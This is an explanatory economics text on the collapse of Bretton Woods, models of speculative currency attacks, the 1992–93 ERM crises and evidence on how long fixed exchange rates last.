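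Britain let the pound float in June 1972. American money growth, which had slowed after the 1971 crisis, accelerated again, and early in 1973 investors resumed selling dollars. The United States devalued the dollar to $42.22 an ounce of gold on 12 February, and Japan let the yen float within days. On 16 March the Group of Ten accepted floating rates, which they described as temporary.

### Why home goals came first

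A country with a payments deficit and a fixed exchange rate can devalue, hold down its own prices and wages, borrow, or restrict payments abroad. As Meltzer explains, President Kennedy ruled out the first two in 1961 because he had promised to keep gold at $35 and to speed up growth. Kennedy and Johnson therefore borrowed from other central banks, taxed foreign securities and limited bank lending abroad. These measures gave them more time but didn't fix the cause of the deficit.

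Meltzer finds little evidence that the Federal Reserve ever tried systematically to set policy to suit the fixed exchange rate, or that any administration from Kennedy to Nixon objected to its not doing so. One legal restraint required the Federal Reserve to hold gold worth 25% of the banknotes it issued, but the United States abolished this requirement on 12 March 1968, during the run on gold.

Joanne Gowa's *Closing the Gold Window* (1983) looks for the reasons inside the Nixon administration. Gowa argues that the senior officials responsible for monetary policy broadly agreed that the system should not constrain American domestic or foreign policy. They were willing to keep Bretton Woods if other countries bore the cost of adjusting. A small group based in the Treasury handled the issue, and few people with a stake in the system had much influence over the decision.

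Nixon's programme fits this account. Truman describes it as designed to help Nixon win re-election in 1972. Congress was considering several bills to restrict imports, one of which had passed the House of Representatives. The surcharge was very popular with the public. In his speech Nixon said he was defending the dollar against speculators, although his government wanted it to fall.

Even officials who valued fixed rates did not always accept what keeping them required. Paul Volcker, who ran international monetary affairs at the Treasury, recalled hearing Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, plead for a return to fixed rates. Volcker's instinctive response was that Burns had "better get back to Washington and tighten money".

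Gowa's explanation has limits. Germany also put domestic goals first when it protected its exporters by resisting revaluation, and Britain and France had delayed devaluing partly for prestige. The United States differed in that it could put its own goals first for years while other countries paid to hold the exchange rates.

### When the partners had enough dollars

In the usual currency crisis, a central bank runs out of the reserves it needs to defend its currency. After 1968 the United States did little to defend its exchange rates. Its partners defended them by buying dollars with their own currencies, which they could create without limit. Goldstein and Neumeyer argue that the system collapsed when the partners held as many dollars as they were willing to hold. They call this a "reverse" speculative attack because it hits the country with the stronger currency and increases its reserves.

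Their model has two countries, which we can call the United States and Germany. Credit grows faster in the United States. The fixed exchange rate keeps inflation the same in both countries, at a rate between their two rates of credit growth, so Americans end up with more dollars than they want to hold. The surplus flows to Germany, where the central bank buys it. Investors know the bank will stop buying at some ceiling and the dollar will then start to fall. Just before that point, they exchange dollars for marks all at once, which pushes the bank to its ceiling.

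The collapse comes after T years, where

T = ln(E / S) ÷ (American credit growth – German credit growth).

E is the official dollar price of a mark. S is the price a mark would have had at the start if it had floated with the Bundesbank already holding the most dollars it would accept. This floating price rises each year by the difference in credit growth between the two countries, and the peg ends when it reaches the official price. Credit growth is estimated at 4.0% and –1.1%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. If E starts 7.5% above S, the peg lasts about 1.4 years, from January 1970 to the end of May 1971. A higher limit on the Bundesbank's dollar holdings lowers S and so postpones the collapse. The peg never collapses if credit grows equally fast in both countries or if there is no limit.

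The model reproduces the dates of the crises exactly, but only because Goldstein and Neumeyer chose the ceiling to fit them. Their figures suggest that nobody could have used it to forecast the date. Raising the ceiling, which represents the most the Bundesbank would tolerate, from 7.8% to 8.4% of German output delays the collapse by 22 months, from May 1971 to March 1973.

The size of the attacks is a fairer test. For May 1971, the model predicts that German reserves should jump by about 3% of output. They rose by 0.8%, or close to 2% counting dollars the Bundesbank had agreed to buy later. For the whole period to March 1973, the model again predicts about 3%, and the actual rise was 2.7%. This match is less impressive than it looks because it compares a single moment in the model with almost two years of purchases. For Japan, the predictions are within about half a percentage point of the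 actual figures in both crises. The model also wrongly predicts falling prices in Germany after the float.

Other evidence supports the basic mechanism. Central bank credit grew faster in Italy than in the United States, and Italy faced attacks on the lira instead of the dollar. At the Bundesbank's meeting on 5 May 1971, one council member said that the bank's dollar purchases had reached "the limit of what is bearable". Yet Germany accepted a new parity seven months later and went back to buying dollars. The limit was a political judgement that governments could revise, but the model treats it as fixed. Garber estimates that foreign authorities absorbed up to $70 billion to defend the system, several times the value of the American gold stock.

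### Repairs that came too late

Governments had tried to solve Triffin's dilemma before the collapse. After long negotiations, they agreed in 1967 to create the Special Drawing Right (SDR), a reserve asset that would exist only as an entry in the IMF's accounts. The IMF would credit SDRs to members in proportion to their quotas. A member short of reserves could exchange its SDRs for a usable currency with a country the IMF chose. Each member had to accept SDRs until it held three times its own allocation.

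The United States hoped that SDRs would let it reduce its deficit without leaving the world short of reserves. France wanted the deficit to end before the IMF issued any. The final rules gave European Economic Community countries a joint veto over when SDRs were issued and how many. The scheme went ahead in January 1970 because the American balance of payments had been in surplus for two years, but that surplus came mainly from American banks' temporary borrowing abroad.

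The Fund set the first allocation of SDRs at $9.5 billion over three years to relieve an expected shortage of reserves. By then the outflow of dollars was creating a glut instead, and Bordo finds that the SDRs added to inflation. They were also less useful than dollars because private firms could not hold them and they paid little interest. Above all, the scheme did not limit how many dollars the United States could send abroad.

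Another possible repair was to raise the official price of gold so that the existing stock would cover more claims. Meltzer argued that a 50% increase could have preserved the system well into the 1970s if American inflation had stayed low. American officials feared that one increase would lead people to expect another. An increase would also have rewarded countries such as France that had converted their dollars to gold, at the expense of those that had agreed to wait.

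After the Smithsonian meeting, IMF members set up the Committee of Twenty to design a new system of parities. It considered a rule that would press surplus countries as well as deficit countries to adjust, which would have constrained Germany and Japan. It also considered requiring countries to settle their deficits in gold or SDRs, which would have constrained the United States. The parities collapsed while the committee was still working, and Truman judges that it stopped well short of agreement on either rule. The looser arrangements that followed have lasted far longer than Bretton Woods did.

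### Did the system need a hegemon?

Kindleberger, one of the three dissenters of 1966, made the influential argument in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. He argued that a stable system needs one country that will keep its markets open and lend in a crisis. Robert Gilpin, a political scientist, placed more emphasis on power. He argued that a dominant state builds an international order that serves its interests, and that the order weakens as rivals grow and the cost of maintaining it rises. These ideas became known as hegemonic stability theory.

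Robert Keohane and Duncan Snidal questioned whether cooperation must end when the hegemon declines. Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international institutions can outlast the power that created them, because they help governments check on one another and make new agreements easier to negotiate. Snidal argued in 1985 that a few large states can replace a single leader. Suppose a stable system costs 8 units a year. A hegemon that gains 10 from it will pay the whole cost. If its gain falls to 6 and two other countries gain 5 each, no country will pay alone, but all three can still benefit by sharing the cost.

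Bretton Woods offers some support for the theory. The American share of the world's monetary gold fell from 43% in March 1961 to 29% at the end of 1967. As the gap in strength between the United States and Europe narrowed, European governments became less willing to follow American policy, and no other country or group took over the leading role. The Smithsonian parities, which were set without an American promise to exchange dollars for gold, lasted 15 months.

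But the United States was still by far the largest economy in 1971, and a decline in power does not explain why it let inflation rise. In Kindleberger's theory the hegemon steadies the system, but the United States was the main source of the disturbance. Its partners carried most of the cost of the final years, as we would expect from Snidal's argument. Their cooperation was fragile, though. Willem Buiter, commenting on Garber's paper, noted that any of several central banks could stop buying dollars on its own, and that each one that stopped put more pressure on the rest.

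Keohane's argument fits the institutions better than the exchange rates. The IMF and the freedom to exchange currencies for trade both survived, but neither required the United States to restrain its own monetary policy. Fixed rates did require that restraint, and the IMF had no way to enforce it.

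## Why do attacks on fixed exchange rates come so suddenly?

The strains on the Gold Pool and the dollar built up over years, but the attacks took days or hours. A speculative attack is a sudden mass sale of a currency by holders who expect its peg to break. Economists' earliest models of these attacks explain why a peg that is certain to fail ends in an attack instead of a slow decline. Later models explain how an attack can break a peg that might otherwise have survived. Both help explain the European crisis of 1992 and 1993, in which Britain and Italy gave up their pegs on the same day, but the later models explain more of it.

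### Selling gold at a fixed price

In 1978 Stephen Salant and Dale Henderson studied a government that fixes the price of gold by buying gold and selling it from its own stock. *The Logic of Currency Crises* (Obstfeld, 1994) gives a simple version of their argument.

Gold pays no interest, so investors will hold it only if they expect its price to rise as fast as their money would grow in bonds. While the government fixes the price, gold earns them nothing, so they sell it to the government and buy bonds. Jewellers and manufacturers still use gold, and the government's stock shrinks as it supplies them.

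Suppose, with invented figures, that the government starts with 50 tonnes, that users take 1 tonne a year at the official price, and that bonds pay 5% a year after inflation. The stock seems large enough for 50 years. But investors also think about the shadow price, which is what gold would cost if the government stopped fixing the price and sold them everything it had left. The shadow price is low while gold is plentiful and rises as the stock shrinks. If every 1% rise in price reduces use by 1%, the date of the attack is

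stock ÷ yearly use – 1 ÷ interest rate = 50 – 1 ÷ 0.05 = year 30.

In that year the shadow price reaches the official price, and investors buy the remaining 20 tonnes at once. The price then rises by 5% a year, use falls by 5% a year, and the 20 tonnes are just enough to cover all later use.

### The date of an attack on a currency

Paul Krugman applied this reasoning to currencies in 1979. In his model, the central bank's reserves take the place of the gold. The government covers its budget deficit by creating new money. The public does not want to hold the extra money and exchanges it for foreign currency at the official rate, which shrinks the reserves.

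Robert Flood and Peter Garber published a version in 1984 that is simple enough to solve by hand. Flood and Kramer (1996), in *Economic Models of Speculative Attacks and the Drachma Crisis of May 1994*, derive it in full. It starts from the amount of money the public wants to hold:

money demanded = β × s – α × (monthly rise in s).

Here s is the price of a dollar in the home currency. When s is higher, goods cost more and people need more money to pay for them. When s is rising, the home currency is losing value and people want to hold less of it. The numbers β and α measure the strength of these two effects.

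The supply of money equals the central bank's reserves plus D, the credit it has created at home. D grows by μ a month. While the peg holds, the demand for money does not change, so each month's new credit costs the bank μ of reserves. Once the reserves are gone, D is the whole money supply, the currency floats, and the price of a dollar rises by μ/β a month. Putting this into the equation gives the shadow price of a dollar:

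shadow price = (D + kμ) ÷ β, where k = α/β.

The attack comes when the shadow price reaches the official price. At the official price the public wants to hold exactly as much money as existed at the start, which was the initial reserves, R, plus the initial credit. So the attack comes when credit has grown by R – kμ. Since credit grows by μ a month, this takes

R/μ – k months.

Suppose that R is 100, μ is 5 and k is 6 months. Reserves would last 20 months at that rate, but the attack comes at month 14. By then 70 has drained away, and speculators take the remaining 30 at once. If credit starts at 200 and the official price of a dollar is 1.00, the figures develop like this:

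| Month | Reserves if nobody has attacked | Shadow price of a dollar | Gain from buying at 1.00 if the peg breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.77 | –23% |
| 10 | 50 | 0.93 | –7% |
| 14 | 30 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 16 | 20 | 1.03 | +3% |
| 20 | 0 | 1.10 | +10% |

The table shows why speculators don't wait. Suppose they all planned to attack in month 16. Anyone who bought dollars just before the others would gain 3% immediately, so each would try to go first. That would move the attack earlier until the gain disappeared, at month 14. An attack in month 10 would lose money, because buyers would pay 1.00 for dollars that would be worth 0.93 once the currency floated. Danielsson (2026) similarly points out in *Currency Crisis Models* that a price jump everyone foresaw would offer an infinite rate of profit to those who bought just before it.

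The size of the attack is set by how far demand for the currency falls. After month 14 the currency loses about 1.7% of its value each month, so people want to hold 30 less of it. They get rid of that 30 by buying the last of the reserves. If demand for the currency did not depend on how fast it was losing value (k = 0), the reserves would drain smoothly until month 20 without any attack.

### What these models leave out

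In the simple model everyone can calculate the date of the attack, but real attacks often surprise people. Flood and Garber accounted for this by letting credit grow unpredictably in the model, so that nobody knows the date in advance. Interest rates then rise as reserves fall, and the currency drops suddenly when the peg breaks.

Other problems with the models are harder to fix. Central banks can borrow foreign currency, whereas a government cannot borrow gold that does not exist. *Speculative Attack and the External Constraint in a Maximizing Model* (Obstfeld, 1984) showed that a government that can tax freely can keep borrowing reserves indefinitely, as long as the growth rate of domestic credit stays below the world interest rate. The models also assume that the money an attack removes from circulation is not replaced, but central banks usually replace it. *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes*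 (Flood, Garber and Kramer, 1995) calls this assumption "grossly at odds with actual experience".

Obstfeld's main objection in 1994 was that the government in these models makes no decisions. It keeps creating credit whatever happens in the currency market, until its reserves run out. A real government has several ways to defend a peg, and it gives up when they all seem worse than devaluing.

### When defending a sound peg costs too much

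Once the government has a choice, investors have to guess what it will do, and their guesses can change its decision. Obstfeld (1986) showed in *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* that even a peg that could last forever may collapse if people expect it to. Economists call models of this kind second-generation, and those of Krugman, Flood and Garber first-generation.

One way investors can cause a devaluation is by expecting it and demanding higher interest on government debt. Suppose a government owes 60% of a year's national output and must renew all of it this year, normally at 5% interest. If investors expect a 10% devaluation, they will demand about 15%, which adds 6% of national output to the government's bill. The government can raise taxes to pay it, or it can devalue and repay the debt in money that is worth less. If it devalues, the investors were right to demand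 the higher rate, but the government would have had no extra bill and no reason to devalue if they had trusted the peg.

The extra cost each year depends on how soon the debt falls due. If the government had to renew only a tenth of its debt this year, it would pay an extra 0.6% of output, which it could probably bear until the panic passed.

Expectations of a devaluation can also help cause one through wages. Workers who expect one ask for higher pay because imports will cost more. Higher wages make the country's exports less competitive and raise unemployment, which gives the government a reason to devalue. Obstfeld (1995) describes in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* how high unemployment can leave a peg open to this kind of crisis.

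A game with two traders shows how the same peg can either survive or fail. Each trader can sell £8 billion, at a cost of £100 million. The government will spend up to £10 billion of reserves on the peg and then let the price of foreign currency rise by 10%. A trader who sells alone cannot break the peg and loses the £100 million. If both sell, each exchanges £5 billion at the old price before the government gives up. Each then gains £500 million, or £400 million after costs. The table gives trader A's result first, in millions of pounds:

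| | B holds | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 0, 0 | 0, –100 |
| A sells | –100, 0 | 400, 400 |

A does best to hold if B holds and to sell if B sells. The game therefore has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither trader could do better by changing only their own choice. The peg survives in one and collapses in the other, although the government, the economy and the traders are the same in both. Chamley (2012) calls a fixed exchange rate "an open invitation to a stag hunt", after a game in which hunters catch the stag only if they hunt together.

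Both outcomes are possible only if the amount the government would spend defending the peg falls in a middle range. If it would spend £20 billion, the traders could not break the peg even together, so neither would sell. If it would spend only £6 billion, either could break the peg alone, so both would sell. The £10 billion is how much the government is willing to lose. A recession or an approaching election can lower that amount, so a peg can gradually become vulnerable while the published reserves stay the same.

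But the game does not show when traders will switch from holding to selling. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) points out that by most accounts the European pegs that broke in 1992 had been "ripe" for attack for at least two years. A model with two possible outcomes cannot explain why the attack came in September 1992 and not in 1990 without adding a factor from outside the model.

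### One outcome from slightly different information

Morris and Shin made a small change that leaves only one possible outcome. In their model, each of many traders observes the strength of the economy with a small, separate error. A trader can therefore be nearly certain about the economy and still be unsure what the others believe.

Suppose a peg can survive if no one attacks it and the economy's strength is at least 40, and each trader's estimate of that strength may be wrong by up to 1. A trader who sees 42 knows the true figure is at least 41, so the peg is sound. But another trader may have seen 40 and be unable to rule out 39, so the first trader can't be sure that everyone else knows the peg is sound.

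This doubt determines whether the peg survives. Traders who see that the peg will fall even if nobody attacks will sell the currency. Traders with slightly better news know that many others have worse news and will sell, so they sell too, and the same reasoning then applies to those with slightly better news than theirs. At the other extreme, traders who see that even a successful attack would not cover its costs will hold, and those with slightly worse news also hold because they expect many others to. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single threshold for the strength of the economy. Traders attack and the peg falls if the economy is weaker than this threshold, and the peg survives if it is stronger.

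To find the threshold, consider a trader whose estimate falls exactly on it. Others will sell if their news is worse, but this trader has no idea how many of them that is. Any share from none to all is equally likely. If an attack needs a quarter of the traders to succeed, the trader puts the chance of success at 75%. With selling costs of 3%, the trader is undecided when

0.75 × expected fall in the currency = 3%,

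which is a fall of 4%. Traders will attack if the currency would fall by more than 4% without its peg, and hold if it would fall by less. If selling costs 6%, the threshold doubles to 8%. If an attack needs three-quarters of the traders, it rises to 12% even at the original cost.

Morris and Shin's own formula fixed an attack's chance of success at 50%. *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2001) uses a later result by Frank Heinemann, in which the chance depends on how many traders the attack needs, as it does here. The change matters for policy. Morris and Shin concluded that traders' wealth makes little difference when they are well informed, but under the later formula it does make a difference, because richer traders need fewer allies.

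The model explains the suddenness well. If the errors are small, a slight weakening of the economy can push almost all traders across the threshold together, so that selling goes from almost none to almost universal. News that reveals little about the economy can also start an attack if it makes traders less sure of what others think. Morris and Shin therefore recommend prominent public announcements that everyone knows everyone else has heard. They argue that the $40 billion American rescue package for Mexico in the mid-1990s worked more because it was so public than because it was so large.

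### A test with students

The same theory led other economists to worry that if private information produces a single outcome, giving everybody the same public information might bring back the two outcomes and make attacks unpredictable. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels examined this in the laboratory in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004).

In one experiment, students in Frankfurt and Barcelona sat at computers in groups of 15 and were not allowed to talk. They repeatedly chose between two options, labeled A and B so that nobody would think of currencies. Option A guaranteed 20 or 50 points. Option B, which represented an attack, earned Y points if enough students chose it and nothing otherwise.

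The computer drew Y at random between 10 and 90. A high Y stood for a weak currency, so an attack paid more and needed fewer people. In most sessions, an attack needed 8 of the 15 students when Y was 50, and 3 when Y was 70. In about half the sessions, all the students saw Y. In the others, each student saw a private hint about Y that could be wrong by up to 10 points. Every group made ten choices in each of 16 rounds and learned after each round how many students had chosen B.

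More than 90% of the students followed a threshold rule, choosing A when Y or the hint was low and B when it was high. The averages below come from Heinemann, in *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, and cover the sessions with the rule just described:

| Certain payoff from A | Predicted threshold, private hints | Observed, private hints | Observed, everyone saw Y |
|---|---|---|---|
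| 20 points | 41.8 | 41.8 | 37.6 |
| 50 points | 66.0 | 54.0 | 53.2 |

With private hints, the prediction was almost exact when A paid 20 points but 12 points too high when A paid 50. The students were more willing to attack than the theory implies. But as it predicts, they attacked less often when A paid more, which is like a higher cost of selling a currency, and when an attack needed more people.

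When everyone saw Y and the payoff from A was 20, the theory allowed a group to settle on any threshold from 20 to 76. The nine groups without earlier experience all settled between 32 and 42. Heinemann and colleagues found attacks about equally predictable whether or not everyone saw Y. Attacks were somewhat more common when everyone did, with thresholds 3.6 points lower, probably because it was easier to count on the others.

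This result counts against Morris and Shin's advice but does not refute it. They had in mind announcements that an economy is sound, whereas the students saw the true figure whether it was good or bad. The experiment also left out much of a real crisis. All the students had equal influence and chose at the same moment, so nobody could watch an attack begin and join it. The stakes were small too, with most students earning about 14 to 22 euros. In two extra sessions with much larger payments, students attacked only at considerably higher values of Y, but two sessions are too few to show how much the stakes matter.

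### German interest rates and the European pegs

The European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) began in 1979. Its members agreed to keep their currencies within a band around fixed parities with one another. The band was 2.25% on either side for most members and 6% for Britain, which joined in October 1990. The mark was the strongest currency, so the other members had to follow the interest rates that the Bundesbank set for Germany.

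East and West Germany reunified the same month Britain joined. The German government borrowed heavily to pay for reunification. Spending and prices rose, and by July 1992 the Bundesbank had raised its discount rate, one of its main lending rates, to 8.75%. The other members had to keep their own rates high to hold their parities, even though several had weak economies and rising unemployment.

Governments put up with high interest rates partly because they wanted to join the single currency planned in the Maastricht Treaty. On 2 June 1992 Danish voters rejected the treaty. France announced the next day that it would hold its own referendum on 20 September, and French opinion then moved against the treaty. Traders knew that governments would have less reason to accept high interest rates if there was to be no single currency.

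Finland gave up its peg on 8 September. The pound, which had a parity of 2.95 marks, was soon close to its floor of about 2.78. On 16 September the Bank of England bought pounds all day. The British government raised its main interest rate from 10% to 12%, and a few hours later announced a rise to 15% for the next day. Traders kept selling, and that evening Britain left the ERM. Italy left too, and Spain devalued.

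Second-generation models fit the British case well. Britain was in recession, and many households' mortgage payments rose and fell with interest rates. Traders had good reason to doubt that the government would keep rates at 15% for long, so announcing that rate did not stop them from selling pounds. By the end of January 1993 the rate was 6%.

In a first-generation model, Britain's reserves would limit its defence of the pound, but ERM rules entitled a member at the edge of its band to unlimited short-term credit from the others. However, the Bundesbank was trying to bring inflation down, and buying pounds with new marks would have pushed it up, as buying dollars had in 1971. In 1978 its president, Otmar Emminger, had obtained the West German government's agreement that the bank could stop supporting other currencies if doing so endangered stable prices at home. The limit on support therefore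 depended on a German political judgement, as it had in May 1971, and traders had to guess that limit.

### What the Swedish case adds

Sweden was not a member of the ERM, but in May 1991 it had pegged the krona to a basket of European currencies to show that it was ready to join the European Community. In Obstfeld's account, Swedish reserves showed no downward trend until June 1992, so there was no slow drain of the kind first-generation models describe. But the economy had worsened. Unemployment, which had averaged 2.4% in the ten years to 1991, rose to 5.3% over the following year. The government budget went from an average surplus of 2.5% of national output to a deficit of 7.1%, and the banks were in trouble.

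On 16 September Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, raised its overnight lending rate to 500% a year. This worked, but 500% a year is only about 1.4% a day, so a trader who borrowed kronor overnight would still profit from a 10% devaluation the next morning. Such rates defeat an attack by making it expensive for traders to wait for a devaluation, but the government has to bear them for longer than the traders do.

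In November traders attacked the krona again. The Riksbank sold more than 160 billion kronor of foreign currency in six days, but it did not repeat the extreme interest rates, and on 19 November it let the krona float. By then the government had borrowed so much foreign currency for the defence that its reserves, minus that debt, were arguably below zero. Obstfeld calls the losses "a symptom, and not the cause" of the collapse. In September the government had already accepted as much economic pain as it was willing to bear, and once Britain and Italy had left the ERM, it had less to prove by keeping the krona fixed.

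Greece shows that an interest-rate defence can succeed. Its central bank let the drachma fall at a slow, controlled pace rather than holding it at a fixed price. In May 1994, as Greece removed its last controls on short-term capital, the bank spent about $1 billion in a week, a quarter of its readily available reserves. It then raised overnight penalty rates to 185%. By mid-June the drachma had more than recovered its losses against the dollar. Flood and Kramer attribute the recovery to the sudden rise in the cost of speculating. The Greek government had large debts and deficits, so under a first-generation model its odds would have been worse than Sweden's.

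### How much did traders foresee?

Obstfeld used bank deposits to check whether investors expected the 1992 crisis. A German who kept money in one-month pound deposits from October 1990 to October 1992 earned 1.7% a year in marks, compared with 9.6% on mark deposits. The return on Swedish deposits was slightly below zero. Investors who had expected the devaluations would have demanded much higher interest.

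This counts against any model in which everyone knows the date of the attack. It does not prove that the attacks were purely a matter of expectations, because investors may have known of a small risk each month and asked for a small premium in return. Over a short period that ended in a collapse, that premium would look far too low.

The causes also differed from country to country. Obstfeld accepts that Italy's public finances were incompatible with a fixed exchange rate in the long run, which is close to the first-generation account. But that account requires governments to pay for their deficits by creating money, and Feenstra and Taylor note that most of the countries under attack were unlikely to do so. Tarashev (2004) cites work arguing that, without the attacks, the political commitment to a single currency would have preserved the ERM pegs throughout the 1990s.

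Morris and Shin's model is most useful for explaining the timing of attacks. The Danish vote, the French referendum and statements from the Bundesbank gave traders reasons to wonder what other traders were thinking. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because nobody recorded what traders believed about one another, and it is easy to find some piece of news that came just before any crisis.

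### The wider bands of 1993

The French franc comes closest to being an example of a sound peg that fell because people expected it to fall. France held the franc's parity through the autumn of 1992, and French inflation was lower than German inflation. But unemployment was above 10%, and traders doubted that the government would keep matching German interest rates. On 29 July 1993 the Bundesbank left its discount rate unchanged when many had hoped for a cut, and the next day traders sold francs in enormous amounts.

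That weekend, European finance ministers and central bankers widened the bands from 2.25% to 15% on either side of the parities but left the parities unchanged. Only Germany and the Netherlands kept the narrow band between their currencies.

These models imply that the wider bands made an attack riskier and less profitable. When a currency is at the floor of a narrow band, selling it is nearly a one-way bet. If the peg breaks, the seller may gain 10% or more, and if it holds, the currency can rise only a few per cent before it reaches the ceiling. With a band of 15% on either side, the French authorities could let the franc fall well below its old floor without spending reserves or breaking a promise. A trader who sold it at the lower price could lose heavily if it recovered. The change also removed the nearby floor at which traders knew central banks would have to buy. But the members now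 promised much less, since the franc could move across a 30% range without breaking the rules.

The franc fell at first, but by the end of 1993 it was back inside its old band. This suggests that the parity had been reasonable and that expectations caused much of the damage in July. But the Bundesbank also cut its interest rates that autumn, which removed part of the original strain.

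## Which fixed exchange rates have lasted, and why?

Denmark has not changed the krone's parity since January 1987, and Hong Kong has held its currency close to 7.80 to the US dollar since 1983. The Gold Pool, Bretton Woods and the ERM are better known because they failed. Studying only the failures makes pegs look more fragile than they are. It also cannot show which features caused the failures, because the pegs that survived may have had the same features.

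Economists have tried to correct this bias by studying every peg they could find across many countries. Many pegs break within two years, but a large minority last much longer. Low inflation is the best-supported explanation for why some last. The evidence that legal and institutional devices help comes from a few countries, some of them unusually strong.

### How long pegs last

Obstfeld and Rogoff wrote *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates* (1995) just after the European crises and the collapse of the Mexican peso. They found that "literally only a handful of countries" had kept a tightly fixed rate for five years or more, not counting some small tourist economies, oil sheikhdoms and dependent principalities.

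Klein and Shambaugh (2006), in *The Nature of Exchange Rate Regimes*, examined 125 countries from 1973 to 2004. They counted a currency as pegged in a given year if every month-end exchange rate was within 2% of a single central value. A devaluation ended the peg, even if the government immediately set a new fixed rate. By this strict test, they found 398 pegs. The median peg lasted two years, and 44% lasted only one, but 30% lasted at least five.

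The "handful" of lasting pegs was so small partly because of when they were counted. From 1994 to 1998, an average of 17 countries had pegs at least five years old, the lowest number since Bretton Woods, but by 2000 the number had risen to 36.

Most pegs are short-lived, but a country that has a peg today will probably still have it next year. Suppose that over 20 years, one country keeps a single peg while another alternates between a year of pegging and a year of floating. Ten of their eleven pegs last only a year, but the 20-year peg accounts for two-thirds of the years spent on a peg. In Klein and Shambaugh's data, 82% of the countries with a peg in any given year still had it a year later, and 55% kept it for at least five more years.

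Results also depend on what counts as the end of a peg. Wälti (2005), in *The duration of fixed exchange rate regimes*, treated a devaluation as a change within a regime and counted an exit only when a country moved to a floating rate. The 87 regimes in the sample, from 58 countries between 1974 and 2001, lasted almost twelve years on average. The median was about sixteen years in developed economies and six and a half in emerging ones. These figures measure how long governments kept some kind of peg, even if they changed the rate, whereas Klein and Shambaugh's figures measure how long they held a particular rate.

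Wälti also showed how much the bias toward failures matters. Of the 87 regimes, 36 were still in place when the data ended. When those were left out, the risk of an exit appeared to rise with a regime's age in both developed and emerging economies. When they were included, the risk barely changed with age in developed economies, while in emerging ones it rose at first and then fluctuated.

### Does a peg grow stronger with age?

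In Klein and Shambaugh's data, 56% of pegs that completed one year also completed a second. Of those, 71% completed a third, and after three years the chance of lasting another year was above 85%. They summarised the pattern with a standard formula for survival, in which

risk of ending at age t = constant × t^(λ – 1).

If λ is below 1, the risk falls with age. The estimated λ for pegs is about 0.80, so the risk falls by about 13% each time a peg's age doubles.

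One explanation is that age strengthens a peg. Traders become more confident, firms sign contracts that assume the rate will hold, and a government has more reputation to lose. But the share of pegs that break each year would also fall if the weak ones broke first, even if no individual peg became safer. If 50 weak pegs each had a 50% chance of breaking every year and 50 strong ones had a 5% chance, 27.5% of the pegs would break in the first year. In the fifth year, only about 8% of those remaining would break, because most of the weak ones would already be gone.

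Bleaney and Tian (2017), in *Are Fixed Exchange Rates Still a Mirage?*, tried to separate these explanations. When they compared pegs across countries from 1980 to 2016, the chance of a parity change was 1.3 percentage points lower for each additional year of a peg's age, up to ten. This pattern disappeared when they compared each country only with itself at other times, which suggests that the older pegs mostly belonged to countries that were already less likely to devalue. The test isn't decisive, though, because it leaves out countries that never changed their parity, where age might have mattered most.

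Wälti could not settle the question either. A peg's age still seemed to affect the risk of an exit after allowing for inflation, trade and other conditions, but unmeasured differences between countries could explain that.

A peg's age is a poor guarantee that it will last. Klein and Shambaugh's list of long-lived pegs in 2000 includes Argentina, which abandoned its peg in January 2002.

### A promise with a wartime exception

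Fixed exchange rates lasted longest under the gold standard. Britain kept one gold price from 1717 to 1931, except in 1797–1821 and 1914–1925. The United States kept a price of $20.67 an ounce from 1837 to 1933, with a break during and after its Civil War. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that the promise allowed for these suspensions. A government could stop converting its currency into gold during a major war, on the understanding that it would return to the old gold price after a reasonable delay.

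The rule addressed a problem with government borrowing. A government at war needs loans, but once it has the money, it is tempted to repay in currency that is worth less. Lenders know this, so they charge more or refuse to lend. A promise never to leave gold would reassure them only until a war became too expensive to finance without breaking it. The wartime exception let the government print money in an emergency, and the duty to return to gold afterwards protected its lenders.

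The old parity was essential to this. Suppose that during a war the paper pound falls to 80% of its value in gold. An investor who pays 100 paper pounds for a bond gives up gold worth £80 at the old parity. If Britain later restores that parity and repays the £100, the investor gains 25% on top of the interest. If Britain makes the wartime fall permanent, the investor earns only the interest. Investors who expect Britain to restore the old parity therefore have a reason to buy the pound when it is weak, whereas under Bretton Woods an expected devaluation gave investors a reason to sell a weak currency.

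Britain and the United States were slow to restore gold convertibility after suspending it in wartime. Britain suspended in February 1797, after a run on the banks and amid fears of a French invasion. People expected the suspension to last a few months. The war ended in 1815, but Britain put off its return twice more before resuming in 1821. The United States suspended in 1862 and returned in January 1879, almost fourteen years after its Civil War. The law setting that date had passed Congress by a majority of one.

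The theory is hard to test because the rule set no maximum delay, so almost any eventual return at the old parity can count as following it. Bordo and Kydland accept that Britain's postponements after 1815 departed from the rule. American bond prices in the 1870s are better evidence. Bonds payable in paper dollars yielded less than bonds payable in gold, so investors expected the paper dollar to rise and believed in the return to the old parity before it happened.

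### Why investors believed some countries

In *The Specie Standard as a Contingent Rule*, Bordo and Schwartz (1994) traced the records of 21 countries. From 1880 to 1914, the four they call the core (Britain, France, Germany and the United States) never suspended convertibility. The other seventeen varied widely: Australia and Canada matched the core's record, while Argentina was off gold for 24 of the 50 years before 1914.

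Part of the explanation is that war was a good condition for an escape clause. Everyone could see a war, and a government could not easily invent one to excuse overspending. A financial crisis is a worse condition, because the government's own policies may have caused it. Britain had also kept its promise after the Napoleonic Wars, which gave lenders a precedent.

The core countries also had strong reasons to stay on gold. London earned large profits as the centre of world finance, and Britain wanted to be able to borrow cheaply in the next war. Other central banks lent to the Bank of England in the crises of 1890 and 1907. Poorer countries hoped that convertibility would help them borrow abroad, but the evidence that it did is mixed. British investment in Argentina surged between 1886 and 1889, while Argentina was off gold.

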